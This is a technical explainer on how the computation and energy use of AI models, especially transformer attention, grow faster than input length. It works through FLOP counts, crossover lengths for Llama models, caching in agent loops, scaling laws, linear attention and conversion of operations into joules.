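# The energy and environmental cost of AI model designs whose computation grows faster than their input

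## What superlinear complexity is and how computation uses energy

A computation has superlinear complexity when the work it requires grows faster than in proportion to the size of its input. Many AI models have this property, including most of the large language models behind chatbots, and it affects how much electricity they use. A prompt of 100,000 tokens is 100 times as long as one of 1,000 tokens. (A token is the unit a model processes, which in text is a word or part of a word.) If the work grows linearly with length, the longer prompt requires 100 times as much. If the work grows with the square of the length, it requires 10,000 times as much, and if it grows with the cube, a million times as much.

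If all three programs use one joule, a small unit of energy, on the short prompt, the linear program uses 100 joules on the long one, enough to run a 2,000-watt kettle for a twentieth of a second. The quadratic program uses enough to run the kettle for five seconds, and the cubic program enough for more than eight minutes. Real programs use different amounts of energy on the same short prompt, which accounts for much of the difficulty in comparing them. A quadratic design can use so little energy on short inputs that its growth hardly matters until the inputs become very long, and perhaps few people ever send inputs that long.

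Standard attention, the central operation of most language models, requires computation that grows quadratically with input length, and some models that predict protein shapes contain a step whose computation grows cubically. Someone who can count a design's operations and convert them to energy can work out how much energy the design uses, at what input sizes its exponent matters, and what its developers should disclose so that outsiders can check the numbers.

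### Big-O notation and what it leaves out

Computer scientists write growth rates in big-O notation. Let f(n) be the number of operations needed to process an input of length n. Then f(n) is O(n²), read "order n squared", if there is a constant C such that f(n) is at most C·n² for every n beyond some starting point. Linear growth is O(n) and cubic growth is O(n³). Big-O notation gives only an upper limit, so a linear program is also O(n²), but people usually quote the smallest exponent that fits.

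The constant C can be any positive number, which is the notation's main weakness for estimating electricity use. Suppose one program needs 1,000·n operations and another needs n². At a length of 100, the quadratic program needs a tenth as many operations as the linear one. They need the same number at 1,000, the crossover length, and at 100,000 the quadratic program needs 100 times as many. The labels O(n) and O(n²) are correct throughout, but they don't show where the crossover is.

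In matrix multiplication, the calculation that dominates AI, an algorithm with a higher exponent can be more practical than one with a lower exponent. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Lemieux and Overton, 2026) points out that AI chips multiply two n × n matrices with the ordinary O(n³) method. Strassen's algorithm needs only about O(n^2.81) operations, but programmers have made little use of it, and the methods with exponents below 2.4 remain impractical.

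Big-O notation also drops every term except the fastest-growing one. If a program's cost is n² + 10,000·n, the quadratic term makes up 9% of the total at 1,000 tokens and 91% at 100,000 tokens. Between those lengths, the total cost grows 1,000-fold, which is more than the 100-fold growth of a linear program but less than the 10,000-fold growth one might expect from O(n²). A transformer's cost has roughly this form.

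A chip may perform many more operations than a calculation needs, and a count on paper leaves these out. In *TokenJoule*, a tool for predicting the energy use of language models, Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied an Nvidia A100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) of the kind that runs most AI. When it generated text with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model for only a few requests at a time, the chip performed up to 64 times as many matrix operations as the calculation required. This happens because GPUs multiply matrices in blocks of fixed size. When the data do not fill a block, the chip pads it with zeros and multiplies those too.

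### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) describes them for mathematicians, separating the steps that process each token alone from the step that mixes tokens together.

The model first converts the text into tokens. A common method, byte-pair encoding, repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new symbol. In a toy example from Baptista and colleagues, the eight letters "abcababc" shrink to five symbols once "ab" becomes a single symbol, and to three after another merge. Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, and most common words become single tokens. The choice of vocabulary affects energy use because it determines n, the number of tokens, in every later formula. A vocabulary that halved the number of tokens in a text would cut the quadratic part of the work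 to a quarter.

The model replaces each token with a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The length of this list is the model's width. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates them using parameters, which are numbers learned in training. The model uses the same parameters for every token and for inputs of any length, so a longer prompt requires more computation but not a larger model.

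Within a layer, a small neural network processes each token separately. Doubling the number of tokens doubles this work, so it grows linearly with input length.

Attention is the step in which tokens affect one another. For each token, the layer computes three more lists, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies the token's query by the key of every token in the sequence, giving one score per pair. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to one and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. With n tokens, there are n² query-key products, which means a million for the 1,000-token prompt and ten billion for the 100,000-token one.

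Language models that generate text usually let each token draw only on those before it, a restriction known as causal masking. According to Baptista and colleagues, this cuts the number of products from n² to about half that. Halving the computation saves energy, but big-O notation doesn't show the saving, because half of a quadratic quantity still quadruples when the input doubles. To change the exponent, designers have to drop most of the comparisons between tokens or replace attention altogether. State-space models replace attention with a fixed-size memory carried forward through the text, so their computation grows linearly. Baptista and colleagues caution that such gains can reduce the range of patterns the model can represent.

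### Training, prefill and decode

A model uses energy during training and during inference, which is the use of the finished model. In training, a program adjusts the model's parameters step by step until the model predicts its training data well. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of GPUs running for months, according to Lemieux and Overton, whereas a single query occupies at most a handful of GPUs for seconds. Inference can still use far more energy in total than training, because hundreds of millions of people may use one model and autonomous AI agents send many more queries than people do.

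For training, developers cut the text into pieces of a chosen maximum length, and the quadratic growth in computation applies only within each piece. Doubling the amount of text while keeping the pieces the same length therefore only doubles the computation. During inference, users decide how long the inputs are, so developers have to know or guess those lengths to estimate the energy use.

Inference has two phases that use computing resources quite differently. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, including all the pairwise comparisons among the prompt's tokens. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. Generating each token requires the keys and values of all the tokens before it, so the software stores them in a KV (key-value) cache to avoid computing them again. Prefill fills this cache with the prompt's entries, and decode adds one entry per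 token.

A single decode step compares one new query with all the stored keys, so its attention computation grows only linearly with the length of the text so far. Generating a whole answer of m tokens to a prompt of n tokens takes about m·n + m(m−1)/2 comparisons with stored entries, which is linear in the prompt but quadratic in the answer. For a 500-token answer, moving from the 1,000-token prompt to the 100,000-token prompt raises this count about 80-fold, while the comparisons in prefill rise 10,000-fold. Describing a language model simply as "quadratic" leaves out this difference, which matters a good deal for models that write long chains of reasoning in response to short questions.

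Decode also places a heavy load on memory because the chip has to reread the model's parameters and the growing cache at each step. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), this repeated reading leaves general-purpose AI chips running at a fraction of their peak arithmetic rate. For such reasons, no model uses a fixed amount of energy per token. The amount depends on the lengths of the prompt and answer, the number format, how many requests the server handles together, reuse of the cache, the hardware and the serving software (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, *From Tokens to Watt-hours*, 2026). A published value in joules per token means little without these details.

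### Power, energy and the scale of the total

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy. One watt is one joule per second. Energy is power multiplied by time, and electricity bills state it in watt-hours or kilowatt-hours:

| Unit | In joules | In other units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 watt-hour (Wh) | 3,600 | |
| 1 kilowatt-hour (kWh) | 3.6 million | 1,000 Wh |
| 1 terawatt-hour (TWh) | 3.6 quadrillion | 1 billion kWh |

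A chip with a lower power rating does not always use less energy, because it may take longer to do the same job. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) lists a maximum of 700 watts for one version of Nvidia's H100 chip and 600 watts for a version of the newer H200. Running the H100 at 700 watts for ten seconds would use 7,000 joules, or 1.94 Wh. If the H200 needed twelve seconds at 600 watts for the same job, it would use 7,200 joules. Actual power draw depends on the work and can be below these maximums.

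Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Consumption by data centres that specialise in AI rose by 50%. About 79 million H100 chips running at 700 watts all year would use 485 TWh. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* puts total world consumption at 28,600 TWh, which makes the data centres' share 1.7%, though another IEA page gives 1.5%. For 2030, the agency projected about 950 TWh, and in November 2026 Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* reported roughly 1,000 TWh under one of the agency's scenarios.

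These totals cover all computing and do not show how much of the electricity goes to long inputs or to attention. According to the IEA, if every conventional internet search were a simple AI text query, the yearly total would stay under 4 TWh, but generating video, reasoning at length or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query. These tasks involve long sequences, so length is probably part of the reason, along with larger models and repeated calls. The agency also finds that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Such progress lowers the constant factor in energy use and quickly makes absolute figures out of date, but a more efficient chip does not change the exponent.

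### Why moving data costs energy

Inside a chip the amounts are tiny, and engineers count in picojoules, or trillionths of a joule. Karfakis and colleagues express the energy of a run as

E = Σ Nᵢ·eᵢ + P·T

where Nᵢ is the number of operations or bytes of a given kind, eᵢ is the energy that each one takes, P is the power that the chip draws even when idle, and T is the duration. For the A100 they use 0.70 picojoules per operation in the chip's matrix unit and 104.88 picojoules per byte from its main memory. Reading one byte thus costs as much as 150 operations. The main reason is distance. Every bit from memory has to travel along wires far longer than those within an arithmetic unit, and sending it means charging or discharging them. Memory closer to the arithmetic is cheaper to read, at 38 picojoules per byte for the chip's shared cache and 13 for the small stores beside the arithmetic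 units.

Vartziotis and colleagues use similar values for the H100, equivalent to 0.52 picojoules per operation and 93 per byte, but both sets derive from the same measurements by Antepara and colleagues, so they do not confirm each other. Lemieux and Overton reproduce a table for chips of the A100's generation in which fetching a byte from the same type of memory takes only about 44 picojoules. Even at that lower value, fetching a number takes far more energy than calculating with it. Most of the gap between the table and *TokenJoule* arises because *TokenJoule* also counts the energy for handling the data on the GPU itself, which accounts for 8.5 of its 13.1 picojoules per bit. The remaining 4.6 are close to the table's 5.5.

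The split of energy between data movement and arithmetic depends on how many times the chip uses each number it fetches. On an A100, reading a two-byte parameter takes about 210 picojoules. Applying it to one token takes a multiplication and an addition, which together use 1.4 picojoules. In decode for a single user, the chip reads each parameter to process one token, so data movement uses about 150 times as much energy as arithmetic. In the prefill of a 1,000-token prompt, the chip can ideally read the parameter once and apply it 1,000 times, so the arithmetic uses 1,400 picojoules while the read still uses 210. Servers lower the ratio of data movement to arithmetic in decode by generating answers for many users together, so that one read serves all of them.

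Running time is also not a reliable substitute for these counts. A chip can fetch data and calculate at the same time, and whichever task finishes sooner adds to the energy used without adding to the running time. Some of the A100 runs that Karfakis and colleagues measured had durations within 10% of each other but differed in energy per GPU by a factor of up to 6.6.

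## Counting the operations a design needs

To estimate a design's energy use, start with the number of operations it performs. For a language model, anyone can calculate this number by hand from a few of its published dimensions. The unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is one addition or one multiplication.

### Two FLOPs per parameter, six in training

Nearly all of a model's parameters are entries in matrices. When a token passes through a layer, the chip multiplies each entry by one of the numbers representing the token and adds the product to a running sum. Each parameter therefore requires two FLOPs per token, and a model with N parameters requires about 2N. This holds for dense models, which use every parameter for every token.

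Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how a small change in each parameter would alter the model's error. *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model, explains why this takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. For every matrix, the program computes how the error depends on both the matrix's entries and its inputs, and each calculation is as large as the original multiplication. The backward pass therefore adds 4N FLOPs per training token, for a total of 6N. Training on D tokens takes C ≈ 6ND FLOPs.

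Published figures for large models fit this rule well. Meta had a compute budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs for its largest Llama 3 model. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's experiments suggested using that budget to train a model with 402 billion parameters on 16.55 trillion tokens of text. For those values, 6ND is 4.0 × 10²⁵, about 5% above the budget.

Reinforcement learning takes more operations per token because the model also generates the text it learns from. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts this generation separately from the forward and backward passes of training. Generating a token takes about 2N operations, and learning from it takes another 6N. If a second model grades the answers, its forward pass adds more.

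N should include only the parameters used in multiplications, so it leaves out the table that turns each token into its starting list of numbers, because the program only looks up a row there. The final matrix, which scores every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token, counts toward N. Training applies this matrix at every position, but a server processing a prompt has to apply it only to the last token.

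### Attention and the crossover length

Let n be the number of tokens, d the model's width and L its number of layers. For each pair of tokens, a layer takes the dot product of a query and a key, each with d numbers, which requires 2d FLOPs. Adding the weighted value to the average requires another 2d. If every token attends to all n tokens, there are n² pairs, and attention requires 4n²dL FLOPs across all layers.

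A causal mask leaves only 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n+1)/2 of these pairs, or about half, so the attention work falls to about 2n²dL. Converting scores into weights would add only about 1% to the attention work in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, by the count in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025).

The forward pass over an input of n tokens then takes about

2Nn + 2n²dL FLOPs.

The two terms are equal when n = N/(dL). Attention accounts for most of the operations only when the input is longer than this crossover length. In the standard transformer of 2020, each layer had four attention matrices of d × d entries and two feed-forward matrices of d × 4d, or 12d² entries in all. With N = 12Ld², the depth cancels out and the crossover length is 12d. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used this comparison to justify leaving attention out of its training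 estimates. Most of its inputs were only 1,024 tokens long.

*Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) lists the dimensions of Llama-3.1 8B, a widely used open model, including its width (d = 4,096) and number of layers (L = 32). In each layer, the query and output matrices have 4,096 × 4,096 entries each. The key and value matrices have 4,096 × 1,024 each, because groups of four queries share one key and one value. The three feed-forward matrices have 4,096 × 14,336 each. Together, these matrices have 218 million parameters per layer, or 6.98 billion across all 32 layers. Dividing that total by dL, which is 131,072, gives a crossover length of 53,248 tokens, or 13d.

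The "8B" in the name includes another 1.05 billion parameters in the input and output vocabulary tables. Counting the output table would raise the crossover length to about 57,000 tokens. Sharing keys and values reduces parameters and memory use but not attention FLOPs, because the model still computes separate scores for every query.

The same arithmetic for other Llama models gives the following crossover lengths and shares of attention in the forward pass:

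| Model | Width | Parameters in layers | Crossover length (tokens) | Attention's share at 8,192 tokens | Attention's share at 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 0.97 billion | 29,696 | 22% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 6.98 billion | 53,248 | 13% | 71% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8,192 | 68.5 billion | 104,448 | 7% | 56% |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 402 billion | 194,560 | 4% | 40% |

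Wider models cross over at longer inputs because doubling the width quadruples the size of the parameter matrices but only doubles the length of the queries, keys and values. *Distillation Scaling Laws* shows that, for models with the same ratio of width to depth, the crossover length grows with the cube root of the number of parameters, so a model with eight times the parameters crosses over at twice the length. The paper therefore warns against ignoring attention in small models. On the same input, the 405B model still performs about 16 times as many attention FLOPs as the 8B model, and attention is a smaller share of its total only because the other computation grows even more.

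For the 8B model, attention makes up 7% of the work at 4,096 tokens and 13% at 8,192. In a model of the same dimensions that accepted 300,000 tokens, it would make up 85%. Training triples both terms, so the shares stay about the same. Attention's share rises slightly with memory-saving programs that discard the attention scores after the forward pass and recompute them in the backward pass. *Better Models, Faster Training* (2026) puts the backward pass of attention in these programs at 2.5 times the forward pass, and the formula in *MassAlloc Attention* (2026) gives the same factor. At 8,192 tokens, attention would then make up 15% of the training work.

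Developers avoid much of this computation by training on short sequences for as long as they can. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on sequences of 4,096 tokens and then 8,192, and raised the length to 128,000 in six stages near the end, over about 800 billion tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* says Meta waited because the computation for attention grows quadratically with sequence length. By the formula above, using 131,072-token sequences throughout would have raised the computation per token by about 60% for the 405B model and tripled it for the 8B model. These are upper limits, because Meta's mask also stops tokens from drawing on other documents in the same sequence, and a program that skips the masked pairs of tokens does less computation.

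### Long answers and agents that resend their history

When a model generates a token with s tokens in the cache, attention takes 2sd FLOPs per layer for the scores and 2sd for the values, according to *Optimal Hydra* (2026). Each new token therefore takes 2N + 4sdL FLOPs in total. In Llama-3.1 8B, the attention term equals the parameter term when s reaches 26,624, half the crossover length for a whole input.

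Over an answer of m tokens to a short prompt, attention takes about 2m²dL FLOPs in total, the same as in prefill for a text of that length. *Reviser* (2026) points out this equality, which holds because generating a text with a KV cache involves the same pairs of tokens as reading it in one causal pass. For Llama-3.1 8B, a 50,000-token chain of reasoning takes 95 times as many FLOPs as a 1,000-token answer, though it is only 50 times as long. Without a cache, the program would have to process the whole text again for every new token, and the FLOPs for attention would grow with the cube of the answer's length.

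The number of tokens an agent sends to its model can also grow with the square of the number of turns. OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs each tool the model calls, such as a command that reads a file, then appends the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). If each turn adds t tokens, turn i sends t·i tokens, and k turns send t·k(k+1)/2 in total. Fifty turns of 2,000 tokens produce a conversation of 100,000 tokens, but the agent sends 2.55 million tokens over those turns.

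Prefix caching lets the server skip the part of the input it has already processed. With cache hits, the computation that uses the model's parameters grows linearly with the number of turns instead of quadratically. Attention still grows with the square of the number of turns, because each new token attends to the entire history. Without caching, attention grows with the cube. Bolin's statement that cache hits make the model's computation linear instead of quadratic is therefore true of the parameter computation but not of attention.

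| | Without prefix caching | With prefix caching |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter work over k turns | grows with k² | grows with k |
| Attention work over k turns | grows with k³ | grows with k² |
| Llama-3.1 8B, 50 turns of 2,000 tokens | 8.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs | 4.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs |

Caching reduces the total 20-fold in this example if it works on every turn. The server can reuse stored results only if the new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the old one. In Codex, changing the available tools or switching models in mid-conversation causes a cache miss. Bolin also reports that a bug caused misses by listing some tools in an inconsistent order. If the cache fails on the fiftieth turn, the server has to process all 100,000 tokens again, which takes about as many FLOPs as the entire conversation up to then.

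Codex also limits the growth by compaction. Once the conversation passes a certain length, the software replaces it with a much shorter list of items that represents what has happened so far. This caps the computation per turn, so over a very long session the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of turns. Estimating an agent's FLOPs therefore requires knowing its cache hit rate and compaction threshold as well as its model's dimensions.

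### When training data grow with the model

The computation needed for training can grow faster than the size of the model, even if every input is short. The formula C ≈ 6ND is linear in N when D is fixed, but developers may also train a larger model on more text. Two papers, from 2020 and 2022, had as a central question how much more text is worthwhile, and they shaped how laboratories used their computing budgets.

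Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes and fitted curves to their errors. They concluded that most additional compute should go into larger models, with model size N growing as C^0.73 and the amount of training text D as C^0.27, where C is training compute. Ten times the compute would allow a model about 5.5 times as large, trained on about 1.8 times as much text. Under this recipe, training compute grows roughly as N^1.37.

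In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and found that parameters and tokens should grow at equal rates. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model trained with the same amount of computation on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. Training a model with N parameters on D = 20N tokens takes 6N × 20N = 120N² FLOPs, so a model ten times as large takes 100 times as much computation.

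The results of the two papers differ partly because the teams ran their experiments differently. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the steps of training are, to the length of each run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all runs, which made the results of short runs worse than they needed to be. *Distillation Scaling Laws* cites later work that attributes much of the gap to Kaplan and colleagues leaving vocabulary tables, which make up a large part of small models, out of their counts.

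The later result has held up fairly well. Hoffmann and colleagues modelled the error as E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where E is the error that no model can remove and the other terms shrink as the model size N and the amount of data D grow. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays nearly constant because the fitted exponents α and β are nearly equal. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, notes that other groups also found that parameters and tokens should grow at roughly the same rate, although in one case better data lowered the best number of tokens per parameter. Meta's fit for Llama 3 gave 41 tokens per parameter at its largest compute budget, about twice the rule of thumb.

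The 2022 calculation minimises only the computation used in training, but a popular model goes on using 2N FLOPs for every token it processes. Many developers therefore now depart from the rule. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how they train small models on far more text than the rule calls for, so that running them takes less computation. Llama 3 8B is an extreme case. It was trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to *Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation* (2026), which is about 1,900 tokens per parameter. Its training took about 7 × 10²³ FLOPs, more than Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10²³, though Chinchilla is almost nine times as large.

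Training computation grows with the square of N when developers choose to increase the number of tokens in proportion to N, whereas the square of n in attention is part of the design. If a company trains a family of models on the same 15 trillion tokens, the computation grows only linearly with model size. Anyone estimating the training computation of a future model should therefore use the planned number of tokens in 6ND rather than assume a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters.

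### Reordering attention to make it linear

Multiplying three matrices gives the same result whichever neighbouring pair is multiplied first, but the number of operations can differ greatly. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues used this fact in *Transformers are RNNs* (2020) to make the computation in attention grow linearly with input length.

Attention computes (QKᵀ)V, if we leave out the conversion of scores into weights. The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of the n tokens. A layer does this in several heads, each of which handles a slice of every query, key and value. A slice has h numbers, where h is 128 in Llama-3.1 8B. Multiplying Q by Kᵀ takes 2n²h FLOPs and produces an n × n table of scores. Multiplying this table by V takes another 2n²h, so the total is 4n²h per head.

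The alternative order is Q(KᵀV). Multiplying Kᵀ by V takes 2nh² FLOPs and produces a table of h × h numbers. Multiplying Q by that table takes another 2nh², for a total of 4nh², which grows linearly with n. For 100,000 tokens, the intermediate table has 16,384 numbers per head instead of ten billion.

A layer has d/h heads, so it takes 4n²d FLOPs in the standard order and 4ndh in the other. *Hydra Attention* (2022) points out that dividing the same width into more, smaller heads therefore reduces the FLOPs for linear attention but not for standard attention. The two orders take the same number of FLOPs when the number of tokens equals the head size, which is 128 for heads of size 128 and would be 4,096 for a single head as wide as Llama-3.1 8B.

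Standard attention can't use the shortcut because it applies an exponential function, the softmax, to each score before multiplying by V, so the program has to compute every score individually. Katharopoulos and colleagues replaced the exponential with a simpler function φ that acts on each query and key separately, so the program can compute φ(K)ᵀV first. Matching the exponential exactly would require infinitely long lists of features, so linear attention is a different operation from standard attention. The number of operations also depends on φ. If φ includes all products of pairs of features, linear attention needs fewer operations than standard attention only when n exceeds the square of the head size, which is 16,384 tokens for a head size of 128.

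To generate text, a model must also apply the causal mask. Park, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *cuDNN Linear Attention*, write the masked calculation as a running sum. For each token, the program adds the product of its key and value to the h × h table, then multiplies the token's query by the table to get the output. The table replaces the KV cache and never grows, so each new token takes the same number of operations however long the text is. Each layer still takes 4ndh operations. The mask halves the operations in standard attention to 2n²d, so the two methods take the same number when n = 2h, or 256 tokens in this example.

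At 100,000 tokens, attention in Llama-3.1 8B takes about 390 times as many FLOPs in the standard form as it would in this simple linear form. Replacing standard attention in every layer would cut the full forward pass by only 65%, from 4.0 × 10¹⁵ to 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, because the computation that uses the model's parameters would stay the same. At 4,096 tokens, the reduction would be less than 7%.

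Current linear designs need somewhat more operations than the simple formula gives. They make additional adjustments to the table for each token, which *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) represents as k·h² FLOPs per head, where k depends on the variant. GPU programs also process tokens in chunks and apply the quadratic form within each chunk, because large matrix products run efficiently on GPUs. Since the chunk size is fixed, the total still grows linearly with input length.

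Many recent models, including Qwen3.8 and Kimi K3, are hybrids that keep standard attention in some layers, because a table of fixed size can hold only a limited amount of information. For these models, L in the attention term should be the number of standard attention layers. If Llama-3.1 8B kept standard attention in only 8 of its 32 layers, its crossover length would rise fourfold to about 213,000 tokens.

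### Common counting errors

Researchers define a FLOP differently. *What Does a Token Cost?* (2026) counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, as chip makers do when they state peak rates. *Reviser* explicitly counts the pair as one unit. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) also counts the pair once but calls the result FLOPs, so dividing its count by a chip's peak rate would underestimate the running time by half. Its attention term also covers only one of the two matrix products, which makes the term a quarter of its usual value and doubles the estimated crossover length.

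Published formulas also differ in how they treat the causal mask. *Distillation Scaling Laws* compares several and finds that Kaplan and colleagues count only the pairs the mask allows, while Hoffmann and colleagues also count the half it forbids. Efficient programs skip that half, so for models that generate text, the lower count is closer to what a chip computes. Models such as BERT, which read text in both directions, have no causal mask. Their attention term is 4n²dL, and a standard one crosses over at n = 6d.

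Some formulas are only meant for comparing similar models. *The Energy Consumption of Transformer Fine-Tuning* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026) represents the training compute of BERT models as 12Ld² + 3Lnd per token, while the rules above would give 72Ld² + 12Lnd. A constant factor doesn't matter in that study, because it fits its own coefficient to measured energy. But the simplified formula puts the crossover at 4d instead of 6d, and using it to count FLOPs directly would give a result four to six times too low. An estimate should therefore state its formula along with its total.

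Leaving attention out of the count is reasonable for short inputs but causes serious errors for long ones. For Llama-3.1 8B, the 2N rule alone counts 93% of the operations in a forward pass at 4,096 tokens, but only 29% at 131,072. Designs with other superlinear steps, such as the cubic operations in some protein models, need another term for each of those steps.

The opposite error is common with mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. *What Does a Token Cost?* therefore counts 8 of the 128 experts in each layer, plus the small matrix that selects them. Putting the full 30 billion into the 2N rule would overstate the parameter work about tenfold. It would also make the crossover length ten times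 too long, so attention would look negligible at lengths where it already dominates. The total parameter count still matters for memory, because the hardware has to store every expert.

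## Turning operations into energy

To convert a count of operations into energy, estimate how long the chip needs to perform them and multiply by the power it draws:

energy = operations ÷ (utilisation × peak rate) × power

The peak rate is the chip maker's stated number of FLOPs per second, and utilisation is the share of that rate the program achieves.

### One long prompt, and the errors in the estimate

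Suppose Llama-3.1 8B processes a prompt of 100,000 tokens on one Nvidia H200. The forward pass takes 4.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, by the count in the previous section. Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, list a peak rate of 989 trillion FLOP/s and a maximum power of 700 watts for this chip. At 50% utilisation and full power, the pass takes 8.1 seconds and uses 5,700 joules, or 1.6 Wh. A 1,000-token prompt would use 20 joules under the same assumptions, so a prompt 100 times as long uses about 280 times the energy.

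The 50% utilisation figure is the weakest of these inputs. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) measured how busy an H100 was while it processed prompts of up to 16,384 tokens. Multiplications with the parameter matrices kept it 73–97% busy, but attention only 27–73%, with the higher values at longer inputs. Attention accounts for 65% of the FLOPs in the example. If the whole pass ran at 73% utilisation, it would use 3,900 joules, and at 27% it would use 10,500. Attention's lower utilisation may also explain why it starts to dominate running time at shorter inputs than it does the FLOP count. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) found that attention dominates running time somewhere above 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, whereas the crossover length for Llama-3.1 8B is 53,248.

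The formula needs useful FLOPs per second divided by the peak rate, but utilisation figures from monitoring tools often measure something else. For example, Siavashi and colleagues found that one attention program had 12% of the threads the hardware could hold but 95% of the threads its own memory needs allowed. A common counter also showed a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model using about 72% of the chip during decode for 32 users, although half of every block in the matrix unit was padding.

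A chip may be unable to reach its peak rate. When it runs large matrix multiplications, it often hits its power limit, and its firmware then lowers the clock speed. Ma and colleagues saw these multiplications run at 1.5–1.6 GHz in prefill under a 600-watt limit, while light work ran close to 1.98 GHz. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Joule is FLOP* that when a program is held at the limit, its running time is roughly its energy divided by that limit. For such programs, the power in the formula is nearly exact, but the rate is uncertain.

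Assuming that a lightly loaded chip draws 700 watts overstates its power several times over. The estimate also covers only the GPU. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI accelerators take 50–70% of a data centre's power, which would put the facility's total for this prompt at roughly 8,000 to 11,000 joules.

A measurement on a smaller model suggests that 50% is a reasonable guess for prefill. Ma and colleagues measured 13.9 millijoules per input token for a model of about four billion parameters with standard attention, using 32 prompts of 16,000 tokens each. The model's parameters require about 8 billion FLOPs per token. At 700 watts, that works out to 41% utilisation, and counting the attention FLOPs as well would raise the figure. Video generation, covered in a later section, allows a more direct test of the formula.

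### The roofline model

Whether a chip can get anywhere near its peak depends on how many operations it performs on each byte it fetches from main memory. This ratio is the program's arithmetic intensity. The roofline model gives the highest rate a program can reach as

rate = the smaller of (peak rate) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity).

The rate rises in a straight line with intensity until it reaches the peak at the ridge point, then stays flat. An H200 has a peak of 989 trillion FLOPs per second and can read 4.8 trillion bytes per second, so its ridge point is 989 ÷ 4.8, or about 206 FLOPs per byte. Programs below that intensity are memory-bound and those above it are compute-bound.

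Each parameter in the matrices takes up two bytes and requires two FLOPs per token, so the intensity in FLOPs per byte equals the number of tokens that share each read. In the prefill of a 1,000-token prompt, it is close to 1,000, well above the ridge. In decode for one user it is 1, and the H200 can reach at most 4.8 trillion FLOP/s, or 0.5% of its peak. For each new token from Llama-3.1 8B, the H200 has to read about 15 gigabytes of parameters, which takes 3.1 milliseconds, while the arithmetic would take 0.015 milliseconds.

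Ma and colleagues found that their 700-watt chip drew only 147–292 watts in memory-bound decode, partly because it also sat idle while the software prepared the next step. Capping its power at 280 watts had little effect because the chip rarely drew more. Lowering the clock frequency cut decode energy by up to 32% with almost no loss of speed, because the arithmetic units had already been waiting for data.

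Prefill can also become memory-bound if a server has cached nearly all of the prompt. Siavashi and colleagues found that a multiplication that kept the chip about 97% busy on a new prompt kept it only about 9% busy when almost the whole prompt was cached. Caching then reduces energy by a smaller proportion than FLOPs. An agent that adds 2,000 tokens per turn stays above the ridge point, but one that adds a few dozen falls below it.

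### Separate prices for operations and bytes

Using the prefill assumptions for decode gives an absurdly low result. At 50% utilisation and 700 watts, one new token from Llama-3.1 8B would cost 0.02 joules. Reading the parameters alone costs about 1.4 joules at the 93 picojoules per byte that Vartziotis and colleagues use for the H100. A two-price version of the energy equation in the first section avoids this problem:

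E = a·C + b·M + E₀

Here C is the number of FLOPs, M is the number of bytes moved to or from main memory, a is the energy per FLOP, b is the energy per byte moved, and E₀ is a fixed overhead.

Zoubeirou a Mayaki fitted this equation to the measured energy of fine-tuning BERT models on up to four RTX 2080 Ti GPUs, an older consumer model. Even with a separate constant for each way of dividing the work among GPUs, the equation explained only 69% of the variation in energy per training step (adjusted R² of 0.694). A different equation, which multiplies powers of C and M and includes a factor for how efficiently the GPUs work together, had an adjusted R² of 0.853 over 410 configurations.

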